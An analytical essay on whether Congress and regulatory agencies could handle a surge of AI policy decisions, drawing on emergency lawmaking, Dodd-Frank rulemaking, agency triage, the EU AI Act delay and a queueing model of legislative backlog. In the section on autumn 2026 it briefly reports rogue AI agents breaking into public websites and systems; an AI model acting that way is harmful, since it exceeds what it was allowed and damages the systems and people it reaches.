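The US Congress passed four major COVID-19 laws in 49 days, from March 6 to April 24, 2020. The largest was the CARES Act, which cost about $2 trillion and ran to more than 800 pages. Its first version appeared on March 19, and President Trump signed the final one on March 27. No committee went through the text line by line before the Senate passed it 96–0 and the House passed it without a recorded vote.

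The act's loan program for small businesses ran out of money in 13 days, so Congress added more in April. In June, Congress loosened the program's conditions because many firms could not spend the money within the eight weeks allowed. In 2023, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration estimated that more than $200 billion from that program and a related one had gone to potentially fraudulent applicants.

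The British government introduced its 329-page Coronavirus Bill on March 19, and it became law on March 25. The House of Commons completed every stage in one day. Prosecutors later reviewed the first 44 charges police brought under the act and found that all were wrong, mostly because officers had confused its powers over infectious people with separate lockdown rules.

British ministers made the Covid lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, and generally brought them into force before Parliament could debate them. They issued more than 500 pandemic regulations over two years, so counting only acts of Parliament would miss most of the government's decisions.

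| Surge | Major laws | Time | Lost scrutiny | Later corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1933 | 15 | 100 days | Members voted on the banking bill without seeing it | Court struck down central parts of two laws |
| Poland, 1989 | About 10 | 2 weeks | One committee handled the whole package | Parliament tightened unemployment benefits |
| United States, 2020 | 4 | 49 days | No line-by-line committee review of the CARES Act | More money in April, new loan rules in June |
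| United Kingdom, 2020 | 1 main law | 6 days | Commons finished in one day | Prosecutors dropped wrongful charges |

At Mayhew's average rate, Congress would take about two and a half years to pass 15 important laws. In 1933, it passed 15 in 100 days, about nine times as fast. The comparison is rough because nobody selected the 1933 laws by Mayhew's method, but even with a large error, the 1933 pace would still be much faster.

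Each surge of legislation dealt with one emergency, and the executive branch supplied most of the proposals. The usual opponents were frightened, outnumbered or both. A major AI accident could produce the same conditions for one AI problem, such as cyberattacks. Legislators would find it harder to quickly pass separate laws on chatbots, chip exports, power bills and weapons, because each issue has different experts and opponents, and people frightened about one issue may still refuse to compromise on the others.

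A surge also works better when the proposals are ready. Congress could create the Tennessee Valley Authority quickly in 1933 because supporters had been revising the proposal for years. Dozens of AI bills were waiting in 2026, and some of them could provide ready proposals for a surge even if they never get a vote on their own.

### Congress and AI in autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Rogue AI agents had also recently broken into public websites and systems. Members of Congress responded with a rush of proposals:

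- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on a federal program to evaluate and monitor advanced AI.
- Senator John Kennedy planned a bill requiring developers to build in a way of shutting their systems down, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a similar bill in the House.
- Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
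- Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were promoting a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act.

Senator Mark Warner announced an AI agenda in July that covered infrastructure, safety, competition and workers (Office of Senator Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026).

None of these bills had a date for a final vote. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected nothing to pass soon. Rick Scott, a Republican, listed other unfinished work, including the budget and election security, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

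The House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the November elections. Some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Johnson signaled the House would not act before leaving and warned against smothering innovation with regulation. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

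Democrats then won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that begins in January 2027. AI quickly became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) published a letter to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, complaining that the Senate was acting too slowly and suggesting a select committee on AI. Van Hollen proposed creating a joint committee of both chambers and advancing existing bipartisan bills on safety, affordability and national security (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

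### Attention, disagreement or the calendar

A lack of time explains only part of the delay. Johnson could have kept the House in session, as members were asking him to do. Congress can also pass many laws in the weeks after an election. The 118th Congress had passed 106 laws by late October 2024, according to Roll Call, but it finished with 274. It therefore passed about 60 percent of its laws in roughly its last ten weeks, although most of those were minor.

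AI dominated the news and members were competing to introduce bills, but attention was scarce among the few leaders who control the schedule. Scott's list suggests that some senators saw AI as one more item in a long queue. Johnson's remarks suggest a different reason, that House leaders did not want strong regulation at all.

An earlier effort in the Senate supports the view that disagreement matters more. In 2023, Majority Leader Schumer made AI a priority and held nine private forums where senators met with executives, researchers and advocates. No major law on AI safety followed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame Schumer for doing much of this work behind closed doors. Open hearings might have built more public support, but it is unclear whether they would have won 60 votes for a bill.

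The Take It Down Act, which most members supported, passed much more easily. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them. In 2025, the Senate passed it without a roll-call vote and the House passed it 409–2. It took hardly any floor time and became law less than a year after its sponsors first introduced it.

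Even popular bills can take a long time to pass when they involve more money and more interests. Solender notes that crises tend to bring the parties together, citing the $280 billion semiconductor and research law of 2022 as an example. But senators introduced early versions of that law in the spring and summer of 2020, so it took more than two years to pass despite support from both parties.

The elections will probably increase attention to AI policy more than agreement on it. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats as debating how to set rules quickly. But Hickenlooper's letter put the party's likely maximum at 56 Senate seats, four short of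 the 60 it would need to end debate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. Disagreement therefore looks like the main obstacle to limits on frontier models, while narrower bills may just need a leader willing to schedule them.

Stanciuc saw one unusual reason for optimism, because the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that the industry should slow down. Companies' agreement removes a common source of opposition only if they also support the details of a particular bill.

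### Can capacity grow?

Congress has expanded its capacity before. *The Great Broadening* (2019), by the political scientists Bryan Jones, Sean Theriault and Michelle Whyman, describes how the federal government moved into many new areas between the late 1950s and the late 1970s, including environmental protection, consumer safety and civil rights. By Mayhew's count, Congress passed twice as many important laws per term from 1961 to 1976 as it had from 1947 to 1960. It kept up the faster pace for 16 years, much longer than an emergency surge lasts.

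More staff did not cause most of that increase. House committees nearly tripled their staff during the 1970s, but by then the number of important laws was already near its peak, and it fell from 22 in 1969–70 to 10 in 1979–80. Committees may have hired some of the new staff in response to the extra work of the 1960s. Public pressure, social movements and both parties' willingness to use federal power seem to have mattered more. Staff can still affect how well Congress understands the laws it passes. The new Republican majority cut House committee staff by about a third in 1995, and TaxProf Blog cites research that found an especially sharp decline on the tax committee.

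Congress also closed its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. Congress had authorized the OTA in 1972 to explain scientific and technical issues to members of both parties, and the office began work in 1974. When it closed, it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22 million a year. Reformers have often proposed bringing it back. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took over some of the work and created a science and technology team in 2019.

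A new OTA could help members judge questions such as whether an AI company's safety tests were adequate, but it would do less to increase the number of laws Congress passes. The original OTA's studies often took more than a year, and AI companies might release several generations of a frontier model in that time. Faster reports would help, but leaders would still have to find time for them. Better evidence also settles only disagreements about facts. Two senators who accept the same risk estimate can still disagree about how much regulation it justifies.

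Money is a minor obstacle. The bill that funds Congress and its support agencies accounts for only about 0.4 percent of the discretionary budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch*. Legislative agencies requested $8.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, a 17.3 percent increase. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) asked for just $1 million to create an office for capacity and technology in the House.

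In 2026, by contrast, House Republicans proposed a funding bill for 2027 that would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs at the GAO, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who opposed it. Congress would probably lose more analysts from that cut than a revived OTA of the original size could replace.

Hickenlooper's select committee would be quicker to create than a new agency. It could bring together members who understand AI and draft bills that fall under several existing committees. Its bills would still need floor time, and other committees might resist losing control of their subjects. It might be most useful for settling the details of several AI bills in advance, so that Congress would not have to write them during an emergency.

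## How much new work agencies can absorb

Congress often leaves the details of its laws to agencies, which then have their own queue of rules to write. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, counts as one major law, but it required federal agencies to write almost 400 rules. If Congress passed 15 equally demanding laws in an emergency session, agencies would have nearly 6,000 rules to write.

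Agencies can write many rules at once, but legal procedure and the number of experts they employ limit how fast they can do it. The same experts often also have to carry out older laws.

### How a major rule gets made

American agencies make most major rules through a process that dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, with stages that presidents and Congress added later.

| Stage | What happens | Usual time |
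|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Agency staff gather evidence, write the text and estimate costs and benefits | Months to years |
| White House review | The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks the proposal | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Public comment | Anyone can send the agency evidence and objections | 30 to 60 days |
| Revision | The agency answers significant comments and changes the text | Months to years |
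| Second review | OIRA checks the final version | Up to 90 days, with extensions |
| Wait before taking effect | Congress can vote to overturn the rule | At least 60 days |
| Litigation | Opponents ask a court to strike the rule down | Often a year or more |

If each of the two reviews takes 90 days and the comment period takes 60, these stages and the final wait add up to 300 days. An agency with a one-year deadline would have about two months left to write the rule, read the comments and revise it.

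Revision takes so long partly because an agency that ignores a serious objection may lose in court. The Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, drew more than 18,000 comment letters. Five agencies had to agree on the text, and they finished in December 2013, more than three years after the Dodd-Frank Act required the rule. AI-written comments could lengthen revision, and recent court rulings that limit agencies' powers give opponents more grounds to sue.

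In 2009, the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that 16 significant rules it examined had taken about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly 14. In 2012, it found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had taken more than seven years on average to complete the workplace safety standards it issued between 1981 and 2010. At the four-year average, an agency that began a rule on chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would have finished it in late 2026.

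Rulemaking also has a bottleneck at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), whose few dozen staff review significant rules from the whole executive branch. Independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission used to be exempt, but President Trump extended OIRA review to most of their significant rules in 2025. If ten agencies wrote AI rules at the same time, the drafts would probably go to the same few reviewers.

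Agencies can sometimes go faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before they have considered public comments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of AI chips, issued one on November 16, 2026. It added controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centers that let customers use computing power remotely. But skipping the comment period does not shorten the time officials need to decide what a rule should say, and the law firm Wiley called this one "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

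### Nearly 400 rules from one law

Congress gave agencies deadlines for most of the Dodd-Frank rules and in effect created a cluster of decisions by setting many of them on or near the law's first anniversary in July 2011. As that date approached, 131 deadlines were about to pass without a final rule, 105 of them within three weeks, according to InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011).

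The law firm Davis Polk kept count in annual reports, including its *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). Davis Polk (2017) updated the main figures. The fifth-year numbers come from theMReport's *Dodd-Frank* and InvestmentNews' *Dodd-Frank Act's 5th anniversary*, which both used the firm's data.

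| Years after the law | Deadlines passed | Still without a final rule | Finished, of all required rules | Not yet proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 131 | 49 of about 400 | not reported |
| 3 | 279 | 172 (62%) | 158 of 398 (40%) | 127 |
| 4 | 280 | 127 (45%) | 208 of 398 (52%) | 96 |
| 5 | 271 | 79 (29%) | 247 of 390 (63%) | 83 |
| 6 | 271 | 61 (23%) | 274 of 390 (70%) | 80 |
| 7 | not reported | not reported | 280 of 390 (72%) | 80 |

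These figures overstate the share of rules that agencies finished on time. Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only while the rule was unfinished, so a rule that came out three years late moved into the "met" column.

For the first four years, agencies finished about 50 rules a year. At that pace, they would have needed almost eight years to finish the rules for one law. But they slowed to about 39 in the fifth year, 27 in the sixth and six in the seventh. The number of rules not yet proposed hardly changed after the fifth year, which suggests that agencies had run out of easy rules and were leaving the hardest ones alone. The seventh year was also slow because an administration that wanted less financial regulation took office halfway through it.

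The rules that were delayed longest tended to have powerful opponents. Hedge funds and private-equity firms were registering with the SEC within a year after the law passed, but after five years agencies still had not finished rules on executive pay, derivatives and consumer debt. The SEC completed its rule on recovering executives' bonuses after accounting errors only in 2022. Regulators proposed limits on bankers' bonuses in 2011 and 2016, and several of them did so again in 2024.

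Finishing a rule may not settle the matter either. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to write a rule by April 2011 making oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they pay governments. The SEC adopted one in August 2012, and a court threw it out the next year. Congress overturned a second version, adopted in 2016, in 2017 but left the requirement for a rule in place. The SEC adopted a third version in December 2020, ten years after the law passed.

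A staff shortage doesn't explain all of the delay. Around the three-year mark, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had met 41 of its 60 requirements, while the SEC had missed about half of its 95, according to PYMNTS. The SEC had roughly five times as many employees. The smaller agency's rules mostly concerned one market, so its staff could reuse what they learned, and its leaders treated the new rules as their main job. The SEC had to fit its rules around a much wider range of existing work.

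Agencies that move quickly also risk losing in court. In July 2011, an appeals court struck down an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors, because it found the agency's economic analysis inadequate. Some later delays may have come from regulators doing more analysis to protect their rules in court.

### More policies for the same officials

Agencies that take on AI work will add it to a workload that has been growing for decades. Governments adopt new policies faster than they repeal old ones, a pattern political scientists call policy accumulation. Christian Adam, Steffen Hurka, Christoph Knill and Yves Steinebach developed the idea in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (2019). They count each combination of a target and an instrument as one policy, so a limit on a factory's sulfur emissions and a tax on the same emissions are two policies.

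Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) report in the *Conclusion* of *Triage Bureaucracy* that the average number of environmental policies in six European countries rose by 662 percent between 1976 and 2020, and the number of social policies rose by 28 percent. The resources of the agencies that carry out these policies at best stagnated and often shrank. Environmental and social policies also grew across a wider group of 21 mostly rich democracies over the same period, while public employment in 20 of them stayed flat or fell slightly after 1990.

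These measures are crude. The count treats a minor reporting duty the same as a ban on a major pollutant, and officials with computers can process more permits than officials with typewriters. Still, the gap seems to affect results. Limberg, Steinebach and colleagues found in 2021 that new policies improved a sector's performance only when governments expanded administrative capacity at the same time.

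Democracies kept making decisions after the 1970s, and passed more laws and regulations than before, although political scientists such as Anthony King and Michel Crozier had worried that the public's growing demands would leave them unable to decide. Much of the strain moved to the officials who had to carry out those decisions. If AI causes a surge of policy problems, legislatures could likewise pass enough laws to satisfy voters while agencies lack the staff to enforce them.

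Repealing old policies could in principle make room for new ones. Eighteen democracies have adopted schemes that require officials to remove a rule when they add one, but Knill and colleagues doubt that these do much. Every rule acquires beneficiaries who defend it, and no outside body punishes governments that miss their targets. American agencies easily got around their version by packing several provisions into a single rule.

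### What overloaded agencies neglect

In November 2021, England's Environment Agency reported internally that it could no longer do everything the law required. Governments had given it new duties, including work on climate change, while cutting its budget. The agency decided to ignore reports of pollution that seemed to have little or no impact and to concentrate on serious incidents.

This is a form of triage, in which officials deal with some problems first, some later and some not at all. The agency's officers complained that they usually couldn't tell how serious an incident was without visiting it. People also had less reason to report pollution once they learned that officers might not come, so the agency lost some of the information it needed to set priorities well. An AI regulator that stopped following up on minor incident reports could have the same problem, because developers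 and users might stop sending them.

Neglect of this kind is often hard to see from outside. Researchers usually study implementation one policy at a time, so they can miss when an agency carries out a new law well by neglecting three old ones. *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage* (Zink, Knill and Steinebach, 2024) instead covers everything that agencies in five European countries had to do. The later book extended the comparison to six countries.

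Overloaded agencies tend to keep up the tasks that people will notice. *Triage Bureaucracy* reports that German state ministries typically put off long-term planning and tasks not required by law, and that German social policy agencies often neglect preventive planning and support. Knill and colleagues found more triage in environmental agencies than in social ones. They attribute part of the difference to visibility, since voters quickly notice a missing benefit but few people notice a skipped factory inspection. In this respect, testing AI models for rare but dangerous abilities is more like inspecting a factory than paying a benefit.

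How much work an agency neglects depends on more than growth in the number of policies. In England, staff cuts and repeated welfare reforms forced the Department for Work and Pensions to triage its work severely, even though its formal policies barely grew. *Triage Bureaucracy* (2026) describes how the Pensions Regulator took on many new rules and managed well. Much of this evidence comes from interviews with officials, who have an interest in stressing their lack of resources, but that bias would not easily explain such large differences between agencies.

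According to Knill and colleagues, agencies cope better with new work when politicians cannot blame them for failures, when the agencies can get more money or staff as their work grows, and when their employees are committed enough to find ways around shortages. A procedure at Denmark's environmental agency requires policymakers to check whether the agency can enforce a new regulation before they adopt it. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025) describe the opposite case in Italy, where unstable coalitions keep producing laws for agencies whose capacity is flat or falling.

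### Europe postpones its high-risk AI rules

The European Union's AI Act ran into capacity problems before its main requirements took effect. The act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Most of these requirements were due to apply on August 2, 2026.

Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply with the EU AI Act in practice. The European Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025, but the work ran well past that date. Member states had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the act, and many were late. The Commission itself missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

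In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The AI amendments came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These amendments postponed the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028.

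The Commission justified the delay by saying that the standards were missing. Critics saw the delay as a victory for industry lobbying. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had publicly asked the EU to "stop the clock" for two years. The US government was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules.

The timing supports the capacity explanation, because the standards had already missed their date when the companies published their letter. But late standards cannot explain everything in the proposal. The Commission also wanted to weaken companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, which did not depend on the standards. The two causes may also overlap, since many of the experts who write standards work for the companies that will have to follow them. Most likely, a real lack of readiness gave opponents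 of the rules an argument that even supporters of the rules found hard to reject.

The delay also took up legislators' time, since they spent about eight months amending a law they had finished only the year before the proposal. When an agency or standards body cannot keep up, the problem can return to the legislature and take attention from new problems.

### A hundred thousand software flaws

Running the National Vulnerability Database is much simpler than writing regulations, so its overload is easier to measure. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs the database, a public reference on software security flaws. Each flaw has an identifier, called a CVE. NIST's analysts "enrich" the entry by adding details such as a severity score and a list of affected products, which help hospitals, companies and agencies decide what to fix first.

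Submissions to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and were almost a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) describes more than two years of failed attempts to catch up. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported.

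On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyze every security flaw it lists. It now prioritizes certain groups, including flaws in critical software and those that attackers are already known to exploit. It labels the rest "lowest priority" and does not schedule them for analysis. It also shortened its queue by moving the backlog of flaws published before March 1 into the unscheduled category without analyzing them.

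NIST also cut back on two routine tasks, as The Hacker News' *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (2026) explains. The agency no longer adds its own severity score when the organization that registered the flaw has supplied one, and it reanalyzes a changed entry only if the change matters. This avoids duplicated effort, but the organization that registers a flaw is often the software's maker, which may prefer a low score.

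Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. If NIST's analysts kept up their record 2025 pace for all of 2026, they would still leave at least 58,000 of these flaws unanalyzed.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of flaws, or roughly 1,400 out of 100,000. NIST can analyze about 30 times that many, which would be more than enough if it knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit. It doesn't, and it admits that its criteria may miss some dangerous ones. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, but only if they already suspect a problem.

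NIST at least announced what it would stop doing, so security teams can look for another source of analysis or do their own. People who rely on an agency that stops inspecting without announcing it get no such warning.

### Who would carry out AI rules in the United States

The federal body most directly responsible for testing advanced AI is very small. It is part of NIST and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

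CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and it still had no permanent leader in November. It had also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still does some public work. NIST lists a draft guide from the center on measuring how far AI helps people carry out tasks, with comments open until February 2027.

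The think tank IFP, which was arguing for a larger budget, estimated what the center would need to do the work the Trump administration had assigned it, such as testing models for cyber and biological risks. IFP worked out the staff and computing power each task would require and put the total at $26 million a year for a minimal version of the work and $84 million for a full one. The center had about $15 million for 2026, including a temporary loan. Its regular $10 million would pay for about 28 technical employees at IFP's estimated full cost of about $350,000 each, with nothing left for computers or managers. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, which would cover the minimal version.

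The White House also planned to have three of the center's senior officials work there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. This might give the testers more influence and perhaps more money. It could also leave fewer people to run tests, and critics worry that officials would soften findings that embarrass the industry.

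BIS is much larger, but little of its growth has gone to the people who decide on export licenses. Its funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, which also found that the bureau has no long-term workforce plan. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reported that the licensing branch gained only one position in those eleven years, for a total of 218. Most of the other new positions went to enforcement and to a new office that examines foreign technology in American supply chains. During the same period, in 2022, the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips.

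After President Trump returned to office in 2025, experienced officials left the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau issued fewer new regulations, and companies waited longer for export licenses, according to Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026). Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that staff turnover reached nearly 20 percent and that the bureau processed about 25 percent fewer licenses. The government shutdown also contributed to the slowdown, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

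Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a different account of the bureau's licensing, saying that officials had previously been "rubber-stamping" licenses even for sensitive technologies (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). If so, some of the longer waits reflect a deliberate choice to examine applications properly. But that takes more work, and the bureau's budget request suggests that it lacks the staff. It asked for $450 million for 2027, up from $235 million (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). The request would bring it to 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers who would help judge license applications (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*).

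Even agencies with money for more staff cannot hire them immediately. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential services, lost about a third of its staff in cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*). By September 2026 it was rebuilding, but about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model able to carry out large cyberattacks, CISA still had no access to it, according to IFP.

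Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) argues that governments have to build this kind of capacity before a crisis, because new employees need vetting and training and agencies cannot change complex systems quickly. Private employers' job advertisements were already four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. An agency that began recruiting only after an AI emergency would compete for specialists with the companies it had to regulate, and would usually offer less money.

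## An estimate of the backlog when many decisions arrive together

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long AI policy decisions would wait for a legislature. It covers only decisions that need a statute and measures the wait until the statute passes, so it excludes the years that agencies then spend writing rules.

The model has three quantities. A is the number of major AI decisions that arrive during a two-year Congress, K is the number that Congress can settle in that time, and B is the backlog at the end. The backlog changes from one Congress to the next like this:

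B(next) = max(0, B + A − K)

The "max" keeps the backlog from falling below zero, because Congress cannot settle decisions that have not arrived yet.

Suppose K is 4. At the end of 2026, four pending AI decisions involved Congress. If three new ones arrive in each Congress, the backlog falls by one per Congress and clears in eight years. If ten arrive, the backlog grows by six per Congress, from 4 to 22 in six years.

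### Waiting with time to spare

According to this equation, a Congress that starts with no backlog and receives three decisions will never fall behind. In practice some would still wait, because decisions arrive irregularly and Congress cannot save the spare time from a quiet year for a busy one. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard result for random arrivals when A is below K:

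average time from arrival to decision = 1/(K − A)

With K at 4 and three arrivals per Congress, the average decision takes one Congress, or two years. With 3.6 arrivals, it takes 2.5 Congresses, or five years. A 20 percent increase in arrivals thus makes the average decision take two and a half times as long. It also raises the average number of pending decisions from three to nine. With ten arrivals, there is no stable average because the backlog keeps growing.

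These are long-run averages. If the queue starts empty and 3.6 decisions arrive per Congress, the queue takes decades to grow to nine, so the backlog in the early years would be smaller than the formula implies.

The basic model assumes that:

- every decision needs its own statute
- decisions arrive independently, at a constant average rate
- the time Congress needs for each one varies randomly around an average of 1/K, which is six months when K is 4
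- Congress works through a single queue, one decision at a time
- no decision expires, and none comes back once Congress has settled it
- K stays the same however long the queue gets

The order in which Congress takes up the decisions affects which ones wait longest, but it changes the average wait only if Congress favors those that are quick to settle.

### How many AI laws to expect

If K is 4, AI would account for a third of the important laws in a term, based on the average of 12 that Congress passed per term from 1947 to 1990. That is a large share for one subject, but it has a precedent. Binder's *Polarized We Govern?* counts 35 prominent issues that Congress faced in 2001–02, of which it settled about 23. Eight of those 23, also about a third, came directly from the attacks of September 11.

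Another count suggests that four AI laws per Congress is optimistic for ordinary times. *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee 2026) lists 312 priorities that majority parties set in the 20 Congresses from 1985 to 2024. The parties enacted 152 of them, or 7.6 per Congress, so four AI laws would take up more than half of the average total.

A plausible range for K is 1 to 8. If a tenth of an average Congress's important laws were about AI, K would be about 1. The lowest total on record is five laws, and a third of that is about 2. The upper end, 8, is the number of issues Congress settled after September 11, and it is close to a third of the highest total, 22.

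| K | 3 arrivals per Congress | 6 arrivals | 10 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backlog grows by 2 | Grows by 5 | Grows by 9 |
| 2 | Grows by 1 | Grows by 4 | Grows by 8 |
| 4 | Average of 2 years | Grows by 2 | Grows by 6 |
| 8 | Average of 5 months | Average of 1 year | Grows by 2 |

Ten arrivals per Congress exceed every value of K in the range. With three arrivals, the outcome depends almost entirely on K, which nobody knows to within a factor of two.

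### Clusters and committees

If AI decisions arrive in clusters of k, the average time to a decision becomes:

(k + 1)/2 × 1/(K − A)

When decisions arrive in groups of four, the average wait is 2.5 times as long. It rises from two years to five if three decisions arrive per Congress, and from five years to twelve and a half if 3.6 arrive, even though Congress does the same amount of work.

Parallel work helps most at the stage where decisions are stuck. Suppose that in each Congress, three AI decisions arrive, committees can prepare eight bills, and the two chambers can pass four. A decision would take an average of 2.4 years, with about five months in committee and two years waiting for the floor. Doubling the committees' capacity would cut the total to about 2.2 years, while raising the floor's capacity from four bills to five would cut it to 1.4 years.

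A second body adds capacity only if it can make the final decision. If states, courts or agencies settled five of the ten decisions that arrive each two-year term, without needing Congress, the backlog in Congress would grow by one decision per term instead of six.

### Several decisions in one law

Congress already packs many proposals into each law. It passed 906 public laws averaging 2.5 pages in 1947–48 and 362 averaging 24 pages in 2021–22, according to Brookings' *Congressional Workload, 80th-117th Congresses, 1947-2022* (2024). The trend is uneven, as the 240 laws in the National Archives' *118th Congress* list for the 2024 session averaged about 13 pages.

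Researchers can measure bundling by comparing the text of bills with the text of laws, much as software detects plagiarism. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* (2018) describes a study of two decades of lawmaking, which found that about half of the bills that became law were "hitchhikers", the researchers' term for bills enacted inside other bills. The published version of the study, *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020), reports that more Senate bills became law inside House laws than on their own.

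Recent counts are similar or higher. The 118th Congress passed more than 200 bills on their own in 2024 and another 200 inside larger packages, according to the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* For 2025, the tracking site GovTrack found 196 bills inside 61 laws, about three per law. The annual defense law included 40 other bills (The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)* (2025)).

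If each AI law settled two decisions, K would in effect be 8, and with ten decisions arriving each Congress, the backlog would grow by two per Congress instead of six. If each law settled three, K would be 12, which is enough to keep up. The backlog would stop growing at an average of 2.5 decisions per law.

Those counts probably overstate the gain for major decisions. One of the 40 bills in the defense law, for example, concerned first aid kits for police. A major decision is more likely to cause a dispute, and a dispute over one part can block the whole law. Suppose that each decision has an independent chance q of avoiding such a dispute. A law with b decisions then settles an average of b × qᵇ of them. If q is 0.8, a law with three decisions settles about 1.5, compared with 0.8 for a law with one. If q is 0.5, the averages are less than 0.4 for three decisions and 0.5 for one. Bundling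 therefore helps when few people oppose the decisions, but it reduces the number settled when the decisions are highly contested.

Bundles can also win votes by giving each side something it wants, but Curry and Lee found that majority parties used such trades in only 8 percent of their successes. In 54 percent, they dropped the contentious parts of their own proposal. Smaller provisions pass more easily as part of a bundle. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, began as a seven-page bill on mortgage help for service members and grew to 900 pages. It included rules on nursing homes from a Republican bill, though no Republican voted for the final law. A requirement for AI companies to report accidents might pass in the same way, but a power to block new models probably would not.

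### A hundred fast days

K can rise sharply for a short time in an emergency. If Congress worked through AI decisions for 100 days at its 1933 pace, about nine times its postwar average, it would settle about five instead of the usual half of one. If ten decisions arrived during each Congress, one such surge per Congress would still leave the backlog growing by one or two decisions each time.

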